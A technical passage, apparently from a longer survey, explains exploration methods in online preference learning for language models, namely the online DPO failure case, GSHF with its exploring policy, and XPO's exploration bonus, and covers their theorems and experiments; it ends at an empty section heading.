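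Each round in this result is one pair of answers to one prompt, so the numbers do not translate directly into rounds of iterative DPO. A large batch does not remove the problem, and Xie and colleagues note that the same conclusion holds for iterative and offline DPO. Picking the best and worst of eight answers roughly quadruples the chance of seeing a rare answer, which would cut the 134,000 rounds to about 34,000, but the dependence on $\beta$ remains exponential.

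The result applies less strongly to real training for two reasons. First, a language model generalises, whereas in the counterexample nothing learned from other prompts helps with this one. *RLHF Workflow* labelled roughly one pair for each of its 60,000 prompts, which could work only because what the model learned from one prompt carried over to others. Second, two long answers from a real model are almost never identical, so almost every pair changes the policy, possibly towards the good answer. The counterexample fits real training best if its two answers stand for types of answer, such as proofs with and without a certain key idea. Comparing two proofs without the idea may improve their presentation, but it gives the labeller no chance to reward the idea.

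This reading of the bound fits the results of *RLHF Workflow*. Three rounds of training greatly improved the model's conversation, where the starting model sometimes gives good answers already and training can make them more common. The rounds changed its mathematics and coding scores very little compared with offline DPO. One experiment cannot establish the cause, since the reward model or the choice of prompts could also explain the difference.

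Xie and colleagues distinguish this failure from the more familiar problem that offline DPO lacks samples from the current policy. Online DPO has those samples but still fails, because the current policy starts as a copy of the reference policy and has the same gaps in the answers it produces. They call this passive exploration, meaning that the method tries new answers only when random sampling happens to produce them.

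Drawing both answers from the current policy can fail even when the reference policy has good coverage. In the example with A and B, suppose the learner refits the policy completely after each pair. A wins the first comparison with B 27% of the time, although B is the better answer. With only that label, the DPO loss is lowest when the probability of B is zero. From then on both answers are always A, so no later comparison can correct the mistake, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy remains 0.78 below the optimum. The large first batch in iterative DPO protects well against this, because a thousand pairs from the reference policy include about 180 comparisons of A with B, and B will almost certainly win most of them. Continuing to draw one answer of each pair from the reference policy, as Xie and colleagues do in their own method, also helps, because A and B are still compared whichever answer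 the current policy favors.

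## Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback: a main policy and an exploring policy

When both answers come from the current policy, which comparisons the labeller sees is left to chance. In December 2023 Xiong and colleagues proposed drawing the two answers from different policies. One is the *main policy*, the best policy that the data so far support. The other is an *exploring policy*, which they call the enhancer and whose only purpose is to make the comparison informative. The enhancer doesn't have to give good answers, because developers will release only the main policy.

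Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback (GSHF) is named after the Gibbs distribution, the physicists' term for a distribution of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

### The algorithm

The theory describes each answer by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y) = \langle\theta^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle$. The learner knows the features but not the weights $\theta^*$. The feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most $R_{\max}$. For a language model, the features could be the activations of the last layer.

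Each round $t$ has four steps:

1. Fit weights $\theta_t$ by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons collected so far, including any dataset that existed at the start.
2. Set the main policy to the optimum for the fitted reward, $\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta_t,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$.
3. Choose an exploring policy $\tilde\pi_t$.
4. For each of $m$ prompts, draw one answer from $\pi_t$ and one from $\tilde\pi_t$, and add the labelled pair to the data.

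After $T$ rounds, the developers keep the main policy that does best on a validation set. In practice, DPO carries out the first two steps at once, so the update is the same as in iterative DPO.

All the exploration happens in the third step, and Xiong and colleagues offer two ways to do it. If the existing data have good coverage, the reference policy can supply the second answer. Otherwise, it should come from a policy whose difference from the main policy is still poorly understood, and choosing that policy requires a measure of uncertainty.

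### Measuring uncertainty

Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in the $i$-th comparison. The covariance matrix adds up these differences:

$$\Sigma_t = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that keeps the matrix invertible. (The batch version also divides the sum by $m$.) For a new feature difference $v$, the uncertainty is

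$$\|v\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} v}.$$

It is small if past comparisons often differed in the direction of $v$, and large if they rarely did.

Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and the labeller has judged 50 pairs. In every pair the longer answer was also the more accurate one, so each difference was $(1,1)$. With $\lambda = 1$,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 51 & 50 \\ 50 & 51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

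The learner has seen 50 comparisons that involve length and 50 that involve accuracy, yet it cannot tell which of the two the labeller was rewarding. The uncertainty norm reflects this:

| Difference between the two answers | Uncertainty after 50 pairs | After one more pair that differs by $(1,1)$ | After one more pair that differs by $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and more accurate, $(1,1)$ | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
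| Longer only, $(1,0)$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Longer but less accurate, $(1,-1)$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.82 |

A fifty-first pair of the usual kind adds almost no information, but a single comparison between a long, inaccurate answer and a short, accurate one cuts the uncertainty about length by more than 40%. The matrix records which answers the labeller compared but not which won, so the learner can calculate how informative a pair would be before requesting its label.

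The norm also limits the error in the fitted reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\langle \theta_t - \theta^*, v\rangle| \le \kappa\,\|v\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}, \qquad \kappa = C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2} + \lambda R_{\max}^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. The error in any reward difference is therefore at most $\kappa$ times its uncertainty.

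A learner that keeps choosing uncertain comparisons soon runs out of them, because each one enlarges the matrix in the direction it tested. For example, in two dimensions with $\lambda = 1$, the uncertainty of a difference of length up to 1 can exceed 0.5 in at most 45 comparisons, however long training lasts. This limit grows in proportion to the dimension $d$.

Xiong and colleagues use the same norm for learning from a fixed dataset, where they subtract the uncertainty from the estimated reward instead of seeking it out. With $\Gamma(x,y)$ for the amount subtracted, this pessimism turns into a small change to the DPO loss, which becomes

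$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) + \Gamma(x,y^+) - \Gamma(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the winner is the more uncertain of the two answers, the added margin is positive, and training pushes the policy towards that winner less strongly.

### Choosing the exploring policy

Write $\phi(x,\pi)$ for the average features of the answers that a policy $\pi$ gives to prompt $x$. The exploring policy is the one that maximises the uncertainty of its difference from the main policy,

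$$\Gamma_t(\pi') = \kappa\,\|\phi(x,\pi') - \phi(x,\pi_t)\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}},$$

summed over the prompts in the batch, among the policies that satisfy

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_t) \le \Gamma_t(\pi').$$

The left side is the penalty for moving away from the main policy, and the right side measures the information to be gained, so an exploring policy may differ greatly from the main policy only where much remains unknown. The main policy always satisfies this condition because both sides are then zero.

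This rule works because the unknown optimal policy $\pi^*$ also qualifies, with high probability. For a single prompt, the main policy's shortfall is exactly

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) = \langle \theta^* - \theta_t,\ \phi(x,\pi^*) - \phi(x,\pi_t)\rangle - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

The shortfall cannot be negative, and by the error bound, the first term on the right is at most $\Gamma_t(\pi^*)$. Rearranging gives $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t) \le \Gamma_t(\pi^*)$, which is the condition.

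Since the exploring policy has the greatest uncertainty of all qualifying policies, $\Gamma_t(\pi^*) \le \Gamma_t(\tilde\pi_t)$. The main policy's shortfall is therefore at most $\Gamma_t(\tilde\pi_t)$, which the learner can compute without knowing $\pi^*$. The labeller compares answers from these two policies, so new labels reduce this bound. As it falls, the KL limit tightens and brings the exploring policy closer to the main one.

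The example with answers A and B shows the difference from online DPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, suppose A, the worse answer, wins the first comparison. Online DPO with complete refitting then compares A with A forever. Give A the features $(1,0)$ and B the features $(0,1)$, and let $R_{\max} = 1$. The limit on the weights caps the fitted reward gap at 1.41, so the main policy still gives B about once in 12 million answers. An exploring policy that always answered B would have a KL penalty of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL} \approx 1.6$ and an uncertainty of $0.82\,\kappa$. It qualifies once $\kappa$ is above 2. The theory gives $\kappa$ a value of about 7, before including the constant and the logarithm. The next pair therefore compares A with B, and B wins such comparisons 73% of the time.

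Drawing the second answer from the reference policy would also correct the mistake without requiring an uncertainty calculation, since about one pair in ten would then compare A with B. This works here because the reference policy gives B fairly often.

For the general case, Xiong and colleagues split the main policy's error into two parts, using the reference policy as an intermediate point. Comparing $\pi_t$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in every round reduces the error in the reward difference between those two policies. At first, reducing the error in the reward difference between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ depends on existing data, so this option needs good initial coverage. Once the main policy is close to $\pi^*$, the new pairs also help reduce this error.

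### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3 covers the uncertainty-maximising option. Choose a target error $\varepsilon$, a batch size $m = d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ and enough rounds that $T \ge d\log T$. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, some round $t_0$ then has a main policy with

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{t_0}) \lesssim \varepsilon - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t_0})\big],$$

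and the number of labels needed is at most

$$mT = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor, and $\tilde O$ also omits logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. The theorem guarantees only that one of the main policies is good, and it may not be the last one, so the algorithm ends by using a validation set to choose among them.

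This count contains no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, unlike the waiting time Xie and colleagues proved for online DPO. The exploring policy can directly choose an answer the current policy almost never gives, as it did with answer B. It also needs no existing dataset.

Theorem 2 covers the option that draws the second answer from the reference policy. It gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{t_0}) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{\gamma^2 m}} + \kappa\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*) - \phi(x,\pi_{\text{ref}})]\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t_0})\big],$$

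where $\Sigma$ now includes both the existing dataset and the new pairs. Larger batches shrink the first term. The middle term is what all these data leave unknown about the difference between the optimal and the reference policy. If the existing dataset is about as large as the new one, as it was for Llama 2, and covers that difference with a constant $C_{\text{cov}}$, the label count is of order $(d^2 + d\,C_{\text{cov}}^2)/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$. Poor coverage therefore costs extra labels.

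With one pair per round, the uncertainty-maximising version also has a regret bound. Ignoring logarithmic factors, total regret grows no faster than $(d/\gamma)\sqrt{T}$, so running a hundred times as many rounds raises the bound only about tenfold.

These results are better guides to how the required number of labels grows than to how many labels a real project needs. With ten features, a target error of 0.1 and $R_{\max} = 1$, $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ is about 260,000. With 4,096 features, the width of the last layer of Mistral 7B, it is about 43 billion. The required number of rounds rises from about 36 to about 44,000, while the experiments used three.

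The count depends on the complexity of the reward, not the size of the language model. Xiong and colleagues see this as an advantage of fitting a reward model, since judging whether a text is polite takes a much simpler function than writing a polite text. Their experiments with GSHF nonetheless use DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) gives some evidence that leaving out the reward model matters. In its tests, online methods without one improved somewhat on offline RLHF but did much worse than an online method that had one.

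### The cost of a wide reward range

The factor $1/\gamma^2$ looks harmless but can dominate everything else. By definition,

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-R_{\max}} + e^{R_{\max}}},$$

which is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference of $R_{\max}$. The flatter the curve, the less each label reveals about the size of the difference.

| $R_{\max}$ | Win rate at that reward difference | $\gamma$ | $1/\gamma^2$ |
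|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 485 million |

Unless the reward range is small, $1/\gamma^2$ is close to $e^{2R_{\max}}$. GSHF therefore removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ but keeps one on the reward range. The limits on the lengths of the two vectors would also allow a reward difference of $2R_{\max}$, where the curve is even flatter.

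*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that large reward ranges are normal for language models, because one answer is often so much better than the other that nearly every labeller prefers it.

The bound treats every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the most lopsided one possible. The 2025 paper argues that the exponential factor reflects a real weakness of the exploration methods it examines, which came after GSHF, and not just a loose proof. Xie and colleagues had conjectured that no algorithm could avoid this factor, but the paper presents one, SE-POPO, that it claims does. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the problem by measuring regret as shortfalls in the probability of being preferred instead of shortfalls in reward.

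### Practical substitutes for the exploring policy

The uncertainty-maximising step can't be carried out exactly for a large language model, because the features change as the network trains, the search runs over all possible policies, and there is no formula for a neural network's uncertainty. Disagreement among several models is a common substitute for that uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues describe an earlier method that trains five reward models and subtracts the variance of their scores from the average, which reduced over-optimisation. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), later projects have also tried Bayesian models and epistemic neural networks, which are trained to estimate their own uncertainty.

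Xiong and colleagues fall back on a looser principle for choosing the second answer, which is to make the exploring policy differ from the main policy while keeping the KL divergence moderate. They interpret several existing practices as ways of doing this.

One option is to take the two answers from different checkpoints, as Anthropic did. If PPO runs for two epochs, the models saved after each epoch can serve as the two policies. They will usually differ, but not necessarily in ways that are still uncertain given the labels collected so far.

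Another option is to change the sampling temperature, as Meta did for Llama 2. In the example with A and B, a temperature of 2 raises the reference policy's probability of B from 10% to 25%. After the unlucky first label, it raises B from one answer in 12 million to about one in 3,500. But a higher temperature makes every rare answer more likely, and in long texts most rare answers are bad.

Their own experiments at larger scale use *best-of-n sampling*: the exploring policy's answer is whichever of $n$ answers from the main policy a reward function ranks highest. The KL divergence between this policy and the main policy is at most

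$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 1.20 for $n = 8$.

Many papers had treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence is 0.67 for best-of-8 and never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for any $n$, whereas the formula's value grows without limit.

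Beirami and colleagues also show that the gap between the bound and the true value is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely answer. If no single answer has a probability above one in 10,000, the true divergence for best-of-8 is within about 0.01 of the bound, 1.20. Xiong and colleagues' remark that the true value is usually far below the bound is therefore doubtful for long answers.

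Best-of-8 therefore keeps the KL divergence moderate, as desired, but it differs from the theorem's exploring policy in ways that affect the guarantee. It can make an answer at most eight times as likely as before, because the answer must be among the eight drafts. An answer that the main policy gives once in 12 million attempts would still be rarer than one in a million. The theorem's policy has no such limit and moves as far from the main policy as the remaining uncertainty justifies.

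Best-of-8 also selects for high reward and ignores past comparisons. In the example with length and accuracy, a reward function that favours both would pick answers that are longer and more accurate than average. The new pairs would then mostly differ by something like $(1,1)$, a direction in which the uncertainty is already down to 0.14. They would rarely include the informative comparison between a long, inaccurate answer and a short, accurate one.

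The outcome of such a comparison is often predictable too. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of $n$ answers beats an ordinary one at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as judged by the function that ranked them. For $n = 8$ the limit is 89%, and a label that can be predicted with 89% confidence carries only half a bit of information. Such pairs can still be useful for training because they give DPO a clear direction, but Theorem 3 does not apply to them.

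### Multi-step RSO and the 3B experiment

Xiong and colleagues first tested GSHF on Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, a 3-billion-parameter model, using prompts from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference dataset. The starting model had already had supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers from that dataset. UltraRM-13B was the labeller, and its score was also the "gold" reward for evaluation. The KL coefficient was $\beta = 0.1$.

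The offline methods used 77,000 labelled pairs, with both answers from the starting model. GSHF began with 25,000 such pairs and used the remaining 52,000 labels during training, so the totals matched. After one round on the initial pairs, it ran two more rounds in which one answer came from the current model and one from the starting model. The paper calls this option, which relies on coverage, hybrid GSHF. Each round began again from the starting model and trained on all the pairs collected so far.

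The most interesting competitor is another method from the same paper, multi-step RSO. It builds on Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), which tries to give DPO better pairs without any new labels:

1. Train a reward model on the existing comparisons.
2. Generate many answers with the reference policy.
3. Accept each answer with probability $e^{-g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the amount by which its reward falls short of the highest possible reward.
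4. Let the reward model label pairs of accepted answers, and run DPO on them.

The accepted answers follow the distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so they are samples from the target policy. But with a typical shortfall of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the acceptance rate is only $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. With a realistic number of candidates, the accepted answers may therefore approximate the target poorly.

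Multi-step RSO approaches the target gradually. It first trains a policy for a large $\beta$, which is close to the reference policy, then uses that policy to generate candidates for a smaller $\beta$, and so on. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, eleven equal steps would raise the acceptance rate in this example to about 40% per step. The experiment used three steps, with $\beta$ falling from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.1. It also relaxed the acceptance rule, replacing $\beta$ in the exponent with 3 and keeping two of every eight candidates, so the accepted answers only roughly approximated the intended samples.

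The gold rewards below are relative to the starting model. The unfamiliar prompts come from UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. GPT-4 compared each model with offline DPO on 100 prompts, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward, unfamiliar prompts | GPT-4 score against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 0.27 | −0.21 | not reported |
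| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50% |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 53% |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 57% |
| Hybrid GSHF | 2.67 | 2.46 | 65% |

GSHF beat offline DPO with the same number of labels. Each round reached a higher gold reward than the previous one at the same KL distance, and the advantage held at every sampling temperature tested. GPT-4 preferred GSHF's answer on 42 of the 100 prompts and DPO's on 13, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

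The case for collecting labels during training is weaker than it appears from these figures. Multi-step RSO gained 0.44 points in gold reward over offline DPO without new labels from UltraRM, compared with GSHF's 0.52. One hundred GPT-4 judgements are also too few to distinguish multi-step RSO's 57% from GSHF's 65%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training in stages on better answers, regardless of where the labels come from. As in *RLHF Workflow*, Xiong and colleagues conjecture that the reward model's labels help because judging answers generalises better than writing them, but they still consider such labels second best to new human feedback.

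The GPT-4 evidence on unfamiliar prompts is unclear. GSHF's score is 59% in the summary of results, but the detailed counts are 25 wins, 21 losses and 54 ties, which makes 52% if a tie counts as half a win. RSO has the same counts, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.

Because UltraRM both labels the answers and provides the gold reward, a method that learns any bias UltraRM has will score higher, and GSHF could get UltraRM's labels on its own latest answers. The unfamiliar prompts don't remove this problem, because UltraFeedback was part of UltraRM's training data. The design is suitable for testing whether the algorithm finds what its labeller rewards, but only the small GPT-4 comparison tests whether another judge would agree.

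Length is one such bias. The average answer length grew from 161 in GSHF's first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. Offline DPO ended at 241, multi-step RSO at 240 and RSO at 275. GSHF's final answers were about 10% longer than those of its closest competitor, which could explain some of the 0.08-point difference in gold reward.

### The 7B experiment

The larger experiment started from a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 200,000 conversations generated by ChatGPT. Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds of 20,000 comparisons each, using UltraFeedback prompts, UltraRM-13B as the labeller and best-of-8 as the exploring policy. In each round, they trained for two epochs on all the pairs collected so far.

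The final model won 30.49% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, but 24.17% after correction for length. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to UltraRM's preference for long answers. From the second round onwards, the length-corrected score was higher than those of two baselines, Zephyr (an offline DPO model with the same starting point) and RAFT (which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers).

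A further run reached 34.79% after correction. The algorithm stayed the same, but the team used a stronger reward model, filtered the original prompts heavily and added prompts generated by ChatGPT. The model card that sfairXC published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives the total as 60,000 AI-generated prompts and reports the progress by round:

| Model | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Average length |
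|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.63% | 8.01% | 916 |
| Round 1 | 13.26% | 20.81% | 1,205 |
| Round 2 | 23.57% | 27.63% | 1,623 |
| Round 3 | 35.95% | 34.79% | 2,275 |

Answers became two and a half times as long. In the third round alone, they grew by 40%, and the win rate rose by 12.4 points, or 7.2 points after correcting for length. The model improved in ways that the correction does not attribute to length, but the raw win rate would have exaggerated its progress.

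Changing the reward model and the prompts together added 10.6 points to the corrected score, so their separate effects are unknown. In later tests in *RLHF Workflow*, replacing the labeller with UltraRM lowered performance by about ten points, which suggests that the reward model could explain much of the gain.

The comparison with Zephyr has a similar problem. Zephyr was trained on answers from a mixture of other models, whereas GSHF was trained on its own answers, labelled by UltraRM. GSHF's lead could come from the source of the answers, the labeller or the repeated rounds. GPT-4 is also not a fully independent judge, because UltraRM was trained on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback.

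Neither experiment isolates the value of the exploring policy. That would require comparing best-of-8 with an ordinary second answer from the same model, keeping the labeller and prompts fixed. The 3B experiment drew its second answers from the starting model, and the 7B experiment had no version that drew both answers directly from the current policy.

The same group soon changed the sampling rule. Dong and colleagues paired the best answer with the worst, so neither was an ordinary sample from the main policy. Another follow-up, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, extended the theory to preferences that do not come from a reward function.

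## Exploratory Preference Optimization: the current model against the reference model

GSHF explores through its choice of the second answer, but for a large language model nobody can compute the choice its strongest guarantee requires. In May 2024 Xie and colleagues introduced Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which instead takes the second answer from the reference policy and puts the exploration into the training loss. Apart from the sampling rule, XPO changes one line of online DPO. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

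### The algorithm

XPO starts from $\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ with no data. Each round $t$ has three steps:

1. Take a prompt $x_t$ and draw one answer, $y_t$, from the current policy $\pi_t$ and another, $\tilde y_t$, from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Ask the labeller which is better, and add the pair to the data as $(y_t^+, y_t^-)$.
3. Fit the next policy to all the pairs so far:

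$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big\{\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_i^+)-\hat r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the model can represent, and $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. After $T$ rounds, the developers keep the policy with the highest $J$, which they estimate on validation data.

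The second sum is the DPO loss, and the first is the exploration bonus, with weight $\alpha$. Minimising $\log\pi(\tilde y)$ makes the policy give $\tilde y$ less often, which moves probability away from the reference policy's answers and towards all others. The bonus doesn't depend on the labels, so it pushes down a reference answer that won its comparison as strongly as one that lost. It also keeps the same strength throughout training, whereas the DPO term weakens for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

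In the earlier example with answers A and B and $\beta = 0.5$, both first-round answers come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so there is an 81% chance that both are A. Online DPO learns nothing from such a pair. XPO adds the term $\alpha\log\pi(A)$, which is lowest for the policy that gives B most often, so XPO moves as much probability to B as $\Pi$ allows. If policies in $\Pi$ can change any answer's probability by at most a factor of $e^2$, B rises from 10% to 74%. In the second round, 69% of pairs would then compare A with B, up from 18%. Real training takes small gradient steps instead of finding the exact minimum, so the shift would be more gradual.

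As labels accumulate, the DPO term takes over. Suppose half of all pairs compare A with B, B wins a share $w$ of those comparisons, and B makes up 10% of the reference answers. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\sigma(\hat g) = w + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\big(\pi(B) - 0.1\big),$$

where $\hat g$ is the fitted reward gap between B and A. The bonus has the same effect as slightly overstating how often B won. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it raises the fitted win rate from 73.1% to 74.7% and the probability of B from 45% to 49%. The theory makes $\alpha$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so this bias is smaller in longer runs.

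### Why the bonus is a form of optimism

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a standard approach to exploration in reinforcement learning theory. The learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that is consistent with its data. If that view is right, the learner earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the learner corrects it using the resulting data. Most optimistic methods estimate the reward of each option and add a term for uncertainty. XPO has no separate reward model and no measure of uncertainty, so it is not obvious that its bonus has the same effect.

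The connection comes from the formula behind DPO, which writes the reward as $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term is also the best achievable value of $J$ on that prompt, $V^*(x)$. Solving for $V^*$ and replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the value which that policy implies:

$$\hat V(x) = r(x,\tilde y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}.$$

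The reward of $\tilde y$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are fixed, so the implied value rises whenever $\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$ falls. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the bonus favours the one that implies the highest achievable value.

Averaged over reference answers, the implied value is the reference policy's mean reward plus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. For the optimal policy in the example, this is $0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25$, which matches $J(\pi^*)$. The bonus therefore rewards distance from the reference policy, measured by the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty in $J$.

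Another formula explains the sampling rule. For any policy $\pi$, and a single prompt, Xie and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(\tilde y) - \log\pi^*(\tilde y)\big]}_{\text{best value minus implied value}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,\tilde y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-\hat r(\tilde y)) - (r(y)-r(\tilde y))\big]}_{\text{error in the implied reward difference}}.$$

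The bonus reduces the first part. The second part concerns the reward difference between an answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, which the labeller judges in step 2. A learner stuck at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has no error in the second part, so its whole shortfall, 0.15 in the example, is in the first. More comparisons of A with A would never reduce it.

This is one reason not to draw both answers from $\pi_t$. Xie and colleagues state that doing so can make exploration fail at small $\beta$ even when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers the good answers well, as in the earlier example of an unlucky first label. The theory also allows other partners, including any fixed policy or an even mixture of all the policies so far. A fixed partner also has problems, as a counterexample in the next section shows.

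In their proofs, Xie and colleagues treat an answer as a sequence of tokens instead of a single choice. If the policy is not yet optimal, the DPO formula for the reward then has an extra error term for each token. Each term measures how inconsistent the policy's implied values are from one partial answer to the next, and they show that the DPO loss implicitly reduces these errors. Their argument holds only if adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text. It would fail if something random happened partway through, such as a user's reply, and they believe the DPO loss is unsuitable for such settings without changes.

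The bonus is exploratory because of its sign. Xie and colleagues note that another group, working at the same time, used a similar term with the opposite sign to make learning from a fixed dataset more pessimistic.

### Coverability and the guarantee

The main theorem makes two assumptions about the set of policies $\Pi$. It must contain the optimal policy, and no policy in it may change the log-probability of any answer by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$ relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. With a suitable $\alpha$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that XPO returns then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

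$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

The error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as for GSHF. Its bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which online DPO cannot avoid in the worst case. Letting $\beta$ shrink as $T$ grows therefore gives a guarantee about the reward alone, without the KL penalty.

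The new quantity is $C_{\text{cov}}$, the *coverability* of $\Pi$:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

Coverage by the reference policy uses the same ratio with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominator. Coverability instead uses the best possible distribution $\mu$, which the learner does not need to know. Coverability is small if *some* distribution represents all the answers that policies in $\Pi$ might favour, even if the reference policy does not.

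| Example | Largest ratio to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Coverability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A and B | 10 | 2 |
| Answers A, B and C | 1,000 | 3 |
| Online DPO counterexample, $\beta = 0.01$ | about 270,000 | at most 2 |

For the first two rows, the best $\mu$ gives every answer the same probability. In the third row, online DPO can take 134,000 rounds to sample the good answer, while XPO needs only one label. The XPO proof restricts the learner to two policies, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^*$, and after a comparison of the bad answer with itself, the DPO loss is the same for both. The bonus breaks the tie in favour of $\pi^*$ because $\pi^*$ almost never gives the bad answer.

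That rapid success depends on having only two policies to choose from. With a thousand unseen answers and nothing to distinguish them, the bonus is the same for all of them, and the learner has to try one after another. Coverability is roughly the number of such trials that $\Pi$ makes necessary. It is at most the total number of possible answers, which is around $10^{51}$ for ten-token answers and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The limit on log-probabilities gives another upper bound, $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, or about 22,000 with $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Xie and colleagues expect the true value to be much smaller when the policies in $\Pi$ resemble one another or spread their probability widely, but the theorem does not give its size for a real language model. If it is close to $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ returns.

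The published version adds a theorem for large batches, which is closer to how developers train. The number of policy updates then grows like $V_{\max}C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon$ for a target error $\varepsilon$, instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Even with two answers, $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 20 updates, ignoring constants and logarithms, while published experiments typically use three.

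The theorem also assumes that step 3 finds the exact minimum of the loss, which is hard because the bonus makes the loss non-convex. In the example with A and B, take $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, and suppose the data consist of one comparison of A with itself and one in which A beat B. The loss then has two low points, one where the policy almost never gives B and one where it almost always does. Gradient descent may settle in either, depending on where it starts. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as $\beta$ falls, and exploration matters most when $\beta$ is small. Still, the loss is differentiable, so developers can train on it. Most earlier optimistic methods of comparable generality involved constrained problems that nobody could solve in practice.

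### The Llama 3 experiment

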